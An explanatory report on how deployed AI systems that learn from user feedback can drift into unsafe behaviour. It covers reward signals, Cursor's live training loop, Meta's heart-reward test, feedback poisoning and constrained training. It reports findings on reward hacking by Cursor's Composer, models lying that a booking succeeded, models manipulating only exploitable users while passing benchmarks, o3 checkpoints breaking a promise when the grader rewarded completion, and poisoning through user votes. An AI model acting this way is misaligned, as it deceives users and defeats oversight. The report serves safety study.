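# Keeping AI systems safe while they go on learning from users after release

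## How deployed systems go on learning, and what a temporary violation is

In continual learning, an AI system keeps learning from its own use after release. A chatbot that keeps notes on earlier conversations does this, and so does a coding assistant whose developer retrains it every few hours on users' reactions. Either system may behave differently in June than it did when testers examined it in January. Users often want such changes, since they don't like correcting the same mistake repeatedly. But the same process can also make a system less likely to refuse requests it should refuse, or teach it to flatter users, without anyone choosing the change.

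Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that generates text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that while the weights stay fixed, users get the same model that evaluators tested, so the test report holds until the next version. Developers do collect feedback and train new versions, but at separate times from use.

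Other paperwork hangs on the same condition. A released model gathers benchmark reports, integration tests, outside sign-offs and red-team reviews (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour), and each of these refers to one exact set of numbers. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of this certification, rather than computing time, the binding cost of learning after release. Many training methods for making a model behave as intended also assume a single static model, according to the abstract of a talk titled *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

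### What changes, and for how long

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper of 2026, sort systems by what changes and how long the change lasts. Their baseline is the frozen system, whose spread of possible answers to a given input is the same for every user at every time. Above it come three levels:

- Within a session, the conversation so far stays in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. An early correction affects later answers, and the effect vanishes when the session ends.
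- Through a store, the system writes text or records that persist between sessions and feeds them back to the model later. The weights stay fixed.
- Through the weights, experience after release alters the numbers themselves, and the change carries over to every later session that uses them.

The last two levels are the ones that can carry a fault from one session into the next.

In the paper's notation, a system after turn *t* of session *s* has an internal state *z*ₛ,ₜ, which may include memories, weights and earlier exchanges. Its answer to an input *x* comes from the probability distribution *p*(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*). A frozen system's state never changes, so the distribution depends only on *x*. If the state changes, the same question can get different answers in different weeks, or for two users with different histories. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a matching definition of an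 update as a step that uses a batch of experience to take (θₙ, *m*ₙ) to (θₙ₊₁, *m*ₙ₊₁), where θ is the weights and *m* is whatever the system retains outside them. A change to either or both counts as an update.

Stores and weights differ most when the system learns something harmful. An operator can delete a harmful note from a file, but a harmful pattern in the weights has no such location, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to remove one reliably. The weights also hold the results of earlier safety training, so new learning can overwrite a refusal as easily as an outdated fact. The dependable remedy is to restore an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, which also discards anything useful the system has learned since.

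Memory alone can change a system's behavior in ways that matter for safety. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 109 tasks in four environments, such as repairing one code library or correcting queries to one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task. Replaying its earlier attempts in the context window raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and training the weights as well raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain came from retained text. But agents with retained experience also frequently skipped inspecting the task and verifying their answer. Adding weight training helped to restore both steps. The experiment measured competence, not safety, but a safety rule might forbid skipping checks, which agents did here after a change only to the text in their context.

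Whether an agent learns more from weight updates or in context seems to depend on the task. On a set of adversarial attacks, *CLaaS* (2026), a research system that updates an agent's weights from its own use, reached three times the final pass rate of learning in context, with half the forgetting.

### One turn of the learning cycle

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and some procedure gives it a numerical score, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

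In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, whose scores predict what raters will prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score, so a lead of two points corresponds to about 88%. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to raise its scores, normally with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters, and an answer can score well because of the reward model's errors. Exploiting those errors is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal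 in a way the designers did not want. Developers do all this in large steps before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. When a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, that does not change its weights.

Learning from live use keeps most of this machinery and puts users where the raters were. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe such a loop at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, for its coding model Composer:

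1. The current checkpoint serves ordinary users at work on their own code.
2. Software on the users' side records how they respond. Most sessions are short, so feedback on a suggested edit arrives within an hour.
3. A data pipeline distils billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) into reward signals.
4. Training calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of those signals, and produces a new checkpoint.
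5. The team runs the new checkpoint through test suites and looks for significant regressions, meaning things the previous version did better.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle, which takes about five hours, starts again.

The sixth step feeds into the first, and this loop separates live learning from RLHF before release. Each version generates the data that will train its successor, so if a version has begun to flatter people, the next batch of reactions comes from people it has flattered. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this feedback between a system and its users makes the course of learning harder to predict than it would be with a fixed stream of data.

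Memory features work more simply and involve no training. The system writes text to a store, later selects entries that look relevant, and places them in the context window with the user's new message. The frozen model then processes them like any other text. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's saved memories at first came only from the conversation in progress and relied on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip in July, and many entries went stale. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories from the chat history automatically, so the user no longer has to prompt the writing. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user's past mention of liking Thai food may affect a lunch suggestion.

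With background curation, a system's behaviour can change overnight even if its weights stay the same and no user has asked for anything. The curation is also imperfect. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show long-term accuracy rising from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so about a quarter of cases on that measure are still wrong.

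### What is in use in 2026

Learning within a session and memory features are both widely used. Memory is spreading from chatbots to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a research preview of a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and curates its memory.

Changing the weights of deployed models is still mostly at the research stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale, meaning learning through changes to the weights, had not reached frontier models. In October Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static" and proposed a method to change that. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists practical reasons for holding back, including the training infrastructure,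 a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities.

Cursor is the clear exception, with a live product whose weights are updated from its users' interactions; Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's account to March 2026. The case is hard to place in the scheme of three levels, because Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary version releases, and every Composer checkpoint is formally a new version that has passed some tests. But releasing a model several times a day, each time trained on the previous release's users, is very different from leaving a model unchanged for months after a long examination. It also goes against the advice in *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models that recommends different timescales for different kinds of learning. In this framework, a user's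 preference can take effect the next day and a changed policy the next week, while weight updates should be rarer and checked with regression tests.

Learning from users after release is an older practice outside language models. Transformer gives the example of social media algorithms, which have long adjusted what people see to match their interests in real time.

### Transient, drift and oscillation

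A safety limit is a stated ceiling on how often or how badly a system may misbehave. Suppose an operator allows at most 1% of responses in any week to break a certain rule. The violation rate is the share that does break it, which is 0.5% for the tested version. The system then goes on learning for eight weeks. The table uses invented figures to show three paths the weekly rate might take.

| Violation rate, % | Wk 1 | Wk 2 | Wk 3 | Wk 4 | Wk 5 | Wk 6 | Wk 7 | Wk 8 | Mean |
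|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Drift | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Oscillation | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.90 |

A transient is the period after a change before behaviour settles. Here, an update arrives at the start of week three, the rate jumps to three times the limit, and by week five it has returned to its starting level. The period above the limit is a temporary violation, because the system was within the limit before and is again afterwards. A temporary violation can end because later learning corrects the fault or because the operator steps in, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a sycophantic update to its model GPT-4o.

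Drift is a lasting movement away from the tested version. No week in the second row looks alarming compared with the week before, so a check that compared each version only with its predecessor would pass them all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how ordinary use could produce this kind of drift. When a coding assistant refuses a request, users sometimes object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Cursor saw a similar movement in something harmless, the share of edits. It fell as Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, until monitoring caught the decline and Jackson and colleagues changed the reward.

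Oscillation is repeated swinging above and below the limit during learning. A delayed correction is enough to cause it. A week above the limit leads to heavier penalties in training, which bring the rate down. The penalties are then eased because the rate looks good, and it climbs again. Each swing above the limit is a temporary violation, but waiting for the system to settle will not help because the cycle repeats.

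All three rows have a mean below 1%, so an operator who reported only the eight-week average could say the limit was met in each case, including the one with a week at 3%. At a million responses a week, that week contains 30,000 violations, compared with the 5,000 the tested version would have produced. Fewer violations in later weeks don't help the people already affected.

Averaging over users causes the same problem. If 2% of users have a violation rate of 20% and everyone else stays at 0.5%, the overall rate is 0.89%, again within the limit. This matters most for memory features, because each user's stored memory changes separately.

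Shorter windows help only partly, because small samples are noisy. At a true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 responses contains one violation on average, but about 8% of such samples contain three or more. Three in 200 is 1.5%, which looks like a breach even though the true rate hasn't changed.

### Counting the extra violations

The harm from a bad update depends on its size, its reach and its duration, and a simple product puts these together:

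**extra violations = (new violation rate − old violation rate) × responses per hour × hours until the operator detects and withdraws the change**

An update might raise the violation rate from 0.5% to 3.0% in a system that gives 100,000 responses an hour. If the operator needs 48 hours to notice and withdraw the update, it causes 0.025 × 100,000 × 48 = 120,000 extra violations. If the rate changes over time, the total is the sum of the extra violations in each hour. If a temporary rise settles before anyone notices it, the total includes only the hours before it settles.

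At a million responses a week, summing over the weeks in the table gives 30,000 extra violations for the transient, 28,000 for the drift and 32,000 for the oscillation. The totals are close, though most people would worry far more about the transient than the drift. By the end of the period, the transient is over, while the drift is adding 7,000 violations a week. The formula weights all violations equally, so an operator who cares about severity has to keep a separate count for each grade of harm.

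Every safeguard for a system that learns in use acts on at least one of the three factors. Several keep the new violation rate close to the old one: careful choice of training signals, constraints during training, protection of earlier safety training, control over stored memories, tests before release, and evaluation of the whole path that learning may take. Staged rollout, which means releasing an update to a small share of users first, reduces the responses per hour. Monitoring and rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version, reduce the hours. Noticing a fault sooner also limits how many later versions descend from the faulty one. A team that releases every five hours and takes two days to notice a fault will have released nine more versions by then.

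The second and third factors are not independent. Suppose an alarm needs 10,000 responses to tell a bad update from chance. At full traffic of 100,000 responses an hour, it sounds after six minutes. With the update confined to 1% of traffic, it sounds after ten hours. Users have received 10,000 responses from the updated system in both cases, so the staged rollout has not yet prevented any violations. It prevents them after the alarm, while people read it, look for the cause and decide what to do, because the time this takes doesn't depend on traffic. If it takes a day, the update from the earlier example causes another 60,000 extra violations at full traffic and 600 at 1%.

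## Choosing the user signals to train on and how often to update

A staged rollout limits how many people receive a bad update, but whether training produces one depends largely on what it rewards. The operator of a live system can reward several user signals, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a code edit that the user keeps, a contented reply or a return visit the following week. Good answers tend to produce these signals, but some bad answers do too, so none of them measures whether an answer was good.

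The signals also differ in how often they occur and how soon they arrive. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Cursor's signal, whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, arrives within seconds.

| Signal | How often it occurs | How soon it arrives | How a model can earn it without helping |
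|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | On few answers, since users must choose to click | At once | Flatter the user or approve a bad plan |
| Emoji reaction | On about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot | At once | Sound warm or say goodbye |
| Suggestion accepted | On every suggestion shown | Within seconds | Suggest only what is nearly certain |
| Edit kept | Whenever the model edits code | Within about an hour | Avoid risky edits |
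| Follow-up message | In most later turns of a conversation | With the next message | Comply with requests it should refuse |
| Return visit | Once per user | After one to two weeks | Foster dependence |

### What the reactions record

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how users feel when they click, which is often useful to know. OpenAI said it added this data as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew (quoted in Willison, 2025). But people also like some answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. The paper suggests that either short-term preferences are a weak training signal or people really do want to defer. In both cases, training on these ratings would encourage such conversations.

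Follow-up messages are much more common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations by hand. In WildChat, a collection of everyday use, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback on the first answer. In LMSYS, where people came mainly to compare models, 43 of 74 did. Most of the feedback was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request.

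Praise was the more dangerous signal. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the model for not refusing something inappropriate. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. An operator who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers the model should have refused to give. Complaints seem safer in this respect, since refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether the user then praised the model, complained or did neither.

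Before developers can train on user feedback, they have to find it in conversations, which is hard. Liu and colleagues prompted a small commercial model to do this, and it found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, while 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Training on the content of complaints improved performance on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

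Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute these disappointing results partly to how they were measured. They asked models to revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong model to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

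These figures need some caution because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of what had been fixed in real conversations. They agreed strongly with it on errors the researchers had planted, but even there the judge picked the right revision of the larger model only 55% of the time. A team that uses a model as judge to decide whether feedback training has worked could easily discard a real improvement.

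Much feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify feedback, and it labeled 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest belongs, if anywhere, in the stored memory of the user who gave it, not in weights that all users share.

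Some methods skip the scoring step and learn from the wording of the reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a plain yes or no, gets a sentence, and objects. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and how likely it would have been with the objection *o* already in view. The training signal for token *i* is the difference

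log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎),

where π is the model's probability and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer so far. Tokens that look worse in the light of the objection become less likely in future. This uses far more of the message than a single score does, but it also takes the message at face value, so a user who praises a jailbroken answer would push the weights in the wrong direction here as well.

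Return visits come closest to what a company ultimately wants, but they are the hardest signal to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that retention is difficult to model because it isn't tied to any particular answer. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. Users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but the average share of hearted messages is only 0.1%, so a user who hearts 10 percentage points more is unusually enthusiastic and might have stayed anyway.

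### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta chose hearts because they were unambiguous, numerous enough and linked to retention. Han and colleagues first trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a user would heart a given answer. They trained it on a million examples and, because users heart almost no messages, raised the share of hearted ones to 10%.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, with the usual penalty for changing the model too much. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts. The safety reward scored answers to adversarial requests, while P[Love] scored answers to ordinary traffic,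 so the safety reward didn't directly check how training on hearts affected everyday conversation.

Each version then answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users in a live test. The moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097, and the strong weight raised it by 28%, to 1,280.

The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of the model's responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. The most strongly optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both trained versions ended their answers with a question about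 half as often as before.

Han and colleagues conclude that only the strong version visibly hacked its reward, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself in this way. The boundary seems less sharp than that, since the moderate version got about a third as many extra hearts as the strong one but already showed about 60% as many extra goodbyes.

Training on hearts also lowered the helpfulness score, by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the strong one, and the safety score fell by similar amounts in both. Safety fell partly because people seldom heart a refusal, even a justified one, so P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such examples out of the training data, saw little improvement, and left them in, relying on the safety reward to offset them. That can work, but the refusal rate then depends on the relative weights of the two rewards. Han and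 colleagues measured the safety loss offline, so the live test doesn't show how many more harmful answers users received.

Han and colleagues also propose P[Love] as a check before release. Across ten earlier versions of the model, P[Love]'s average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions for hearts, so none had learned to exploit P[Love]'s errors. P[Love] was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

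### Cursor's loop and its reward hacks

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion shown gets a clear verdict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

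0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Training towards this reward teaches the model to stay silent unless its suggestion has at least a one-in-four chance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Multiplied together, these figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before, with far fewer interruptions.

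Composer, the coding agent whose training loop the previous section described, learns from signals such as whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live comparison on real work rather than a benchmark, Jackson and colleagues found modest gains: 2.28% more edits persisted, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

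The loop also produced two reward hacks. Composer often has to call tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. At first the data pipeline discarded every example with an invalid call. A valid attempt that failed received a negative reward, which made similar attempts less likely. An invalid call received no reward, so it gained some of the probability that the failed attempts lost. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the rewards would favour the behaviour whether or not the model had anything like an intention. They stopped it by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

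The other hack caused the fall in editing mentioned earlier. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could lose points for a risky edit but not for asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the model still had an incentive to ask instead of editing, however rarely it edited. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates drop sharply if nobody intervenes.

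Tab's reward also gives the model a safe option, because staying silent carries no penalty, but its designers chose the point at which silence becomes the better option. Composer's safe options were making broken calls and asking questions, and nobody had accounted for them in the reward. Someone designing a reward can look for such options in advance by listing everything the model could do that would produce no score, and working out when each would be better for the model than being scored.

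The fall in editing is a documented case of a temporary change in a live product. The rate stabilised after staff changed the reward function, but without that change the fall would have been drift. The tests before each release presumably either didn't cover this behaviour or allowed each small change. The fall affected usefulness and broke no safety limit, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users experienced it. Still, the same mechanism could change a safety behaviour. If refusals scored badly and vague answers scored zero, vague answers would become more common for the same reason that questions did.

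### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes cheating better than simulation does. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, but programmers trying to finish their work will object, so an attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. Simulation does have this problem. Cursor reports that training a later model, Composer 2.5, on large-scale synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking.

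But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both of Composer's hacks arose where it didn't. The pipeline had discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so users' reactions to them couldn't affect training. Staff caught the problem with the questions through monitoring. So the evidence from Cursor supports watching a live model closely more than relying on users to catch problems.

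The argument also depends on users being able to tell when something has gone wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when some users can't. The experiments started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models and was then trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The scenarios included political questions and requests for therapy-like advice, help with a booking, and advice on whether to try something harmful.

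When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking scenario, the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error brought poor ratings.

The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour and to treat nearly everyone else properly. It could identify them using background details in the conversation, and the effect didn't depend on a description that called them gullible. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model's scores were no different from the original model's.

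Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed ordinary safety examples into each round, up to 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, but scores on the safety benchmarks improved, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering conversations.** They had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and none of the four variants was clearly best. In the booking scenario it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

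The researchers simulated the users and designed how the exploitable ones would rate the model, so the 2% share is an assumption about the population, not an estimate. The experiment does show that being rare doesn't protect exploitable users if something in the text identifies them. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated them, though the stakes were lower.

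The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because how soon users discover a failure depends on the task. A programmer can run the code and usually finds out within the hour whether it works. The traveller without a booking finds out after leaving the rating, and someone whose bad decision a chatbot has praised may never trace the outcome back to the conversation. Cursor's argument is plausible when a failure becomes visible before the system computes the reward. It is weak for advice, companionship and factual claims that users can't check, and the thumbs-up rates in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that this weakness extends beyond simulations.

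### Users who poison the feedback

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what one ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and votes. The models had about 7 billion weights, and most experiments used 2,000 training examples, 10% of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that endorsed an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%, and the share that endorsed false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general test of knowledge hardly changed, so a routine benchmark wouldn't have revealed the attack.

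The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual number of malicious examples, it went back to its earlier knowledge about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time in a preliminary test. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to write than to make it accept a new claim.

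The most useful finding for operators is probably that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples and much less on their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the false news still won 73% of the multiple-choice trials. This suggests that a large crowd may not drown out a few bad voters, though operators often assume it does. Capping the votes from each account would directly limit the number of malicious examples, but an attacker with many accounts could get around the cap.

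Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, was an early public example of a system targeted by hostile users. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told it to say, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning from users than its reputation suggests. It did show how quickly a coordinated group can start testing a system whose behaviour depends on public input.

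### How often to update

The case for short cycles is partly mathematical. Training estimates how the average reward would respond to small changes in the model's probabilities, then uses that estimate to adjust the weights. The standard estimate is unbiased only if the answers in the data came from the version being trained, which is no longer true of the old data after an update. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users to collect fresh answers. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, compared with about five hours for Composer's full cycle. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. A short cycle also speeds up repair, since a model trained on a corrected reward can reach users on the same day.

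The main drawbacks are noise and lack of time. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's training objective is noisy even with fresh data, and that it takes large batches to make progress. Meta's test shows how noisy a sparse signal can be. With a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain ran from 7 to 187 extra hearts, so the result only just stood out from chance. Detecting a 2% gain equally well would take about 24 million prompts per version. A team that releases several versions a day can't use such a signal to confirm that each is better than the last, and a small loss of safety could be just as hard to detect.

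The system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates much more often, changing a personal agent's weights after every 16 samples. A second model reads the user's next message, votes on whether the previous answer was good, and extracts a correction if the message contains one. If each vote is +1 or −1 and the votes are evenly split, the average of 16 votes has a standard error of 0.25, so any single update is based on very little evidence.

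The system nevertheless adapted quickly. When simulated users in three roles shared one model, it met their preferences after about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14 to 15 for two methods based on stored memories. When each user had a separate model, the advantage over memory almost disappeared, at 15.0 sessions against 15.1. The preferences were easy to recognise, such as longer grading comments or a friendlier tone. One simulated student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it. Learning this preference counted as a success in the experiment, so the speed of adaptation doesn't measure whether the operator would approve of what the model has adapted to.

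Short update cycles also rule out slow signals such as retention. Meta's retention window ends at fourteen days, and a system updated every five hours would go through 67 releases in that time. If users left during that period, nobody could tell which version caused it. Cursor expects its own feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Each reaction should then carry more information, because it concerns a finished piece of work, but there will be fewer reactions.

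The total amount of training may matter as well as how often the model is updated. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that learn to do whatever earns a high score from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. To detect this, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and users or developers want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the users or developers.

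They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

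Nobody has yet run this measurement on a model that learns from live users. The o3 run used automated scoring, and human reactions might be harder to anticipate. But a loop like Cursor's also has a grader, the code that turns reactions into rewards, and the loop has no natural stopping point. If the finding carries over, a model could pass every test it recognises as graded while becoming less reliable elsewhere, and a longer update cycle alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

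A reasonable minimum for the update cycle is the time needed for the harm the operator most fears to show up in some signal. Broken code may show up within an hour or two, so Composer's five-hour cycle leaves some margin. Harm from a chatbot that people consult about their relationships or health is more likely to take weeks to show up, even if users' heart reactions arrive quickly.

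## Holding a safety limit while the model is being trained

Meta's engineers balanced users' heart reactions against safety by giving each a fixed weight in the reward. They couldn't tell from the weights how often the resulting model would misbehave, so they had to train it and measure. In constrained reinforcement learning, the operator instead sets a ceiling on misbehavior, and the training procedure searches for a weight that keeps the model under it.

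Every answer now gets two scores, a reward for being useful and a cost for doing harm. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to each prompt, so every checkpoint of a model has its own policy. If *J_R*(π) is the policy's average reward and *J_C*(π) its average cost, the problem is to

maximise *J_R*(π) subject to *J_C*(π) ≤ *d*.

If the cost is 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 for any other, *J_C* is the violation rate, and setting *d* = 0.01 limits it to 1%. For agents and robots that take many steps, researchers usually add up the rewards and costs over the whole task. They call the problem a constrained Markov decision process.

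### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual method merges the two scores into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = *J_R*(π) − λ(*J_C*(π) − *d*).

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that can't go below zero. Training changes the policy to raise *L* and changes λ to lower it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ can push *L* as low as one likes, so no policy above the limit can win in the end. If the policy is under the limit, the way to lower *L* is to reduce λ. The slope of *L* with respect to λ is −(*J_C* − *d*), so a small step downhill gives

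λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J_C* − *d*)),

where η is the step size. The penalty rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while it stays below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

The penalty weight λ always adjusts late. It is a running total of past violations, so it is still rising after the violations have begun to shrink.

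A toy problem shows the delay. Suppose the limit on cost *x* is 1 and each extra unit of cost brings one extra unit of reward, so that *L* = *x* − *w*(*x* − 1), where *w* is the penalty weight. With a step size of 0.2, each step raises *x* by 0.2(1 − *w*) and *w* by 0.2(*x* − 1), using the values from before the step. Neither changes when *x* = 1 and *w* = 1. No fixed *w* would hold the limit, because the cost climbs forever if *w* is below 1, falls forever if *w* is above 1, and doesn't change if *w* is 1.

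The table starts with the cost at 1.5 and the penalty at its correct value. The last two columns show a damped version of the method, in which the first update uses *w* + (*x* − 1) as the penalty instead of *w*.

| Step | Cost, usual method | Penalty weight | Cost, damped method | Stored penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1.29 |
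| 12 | 0.55 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
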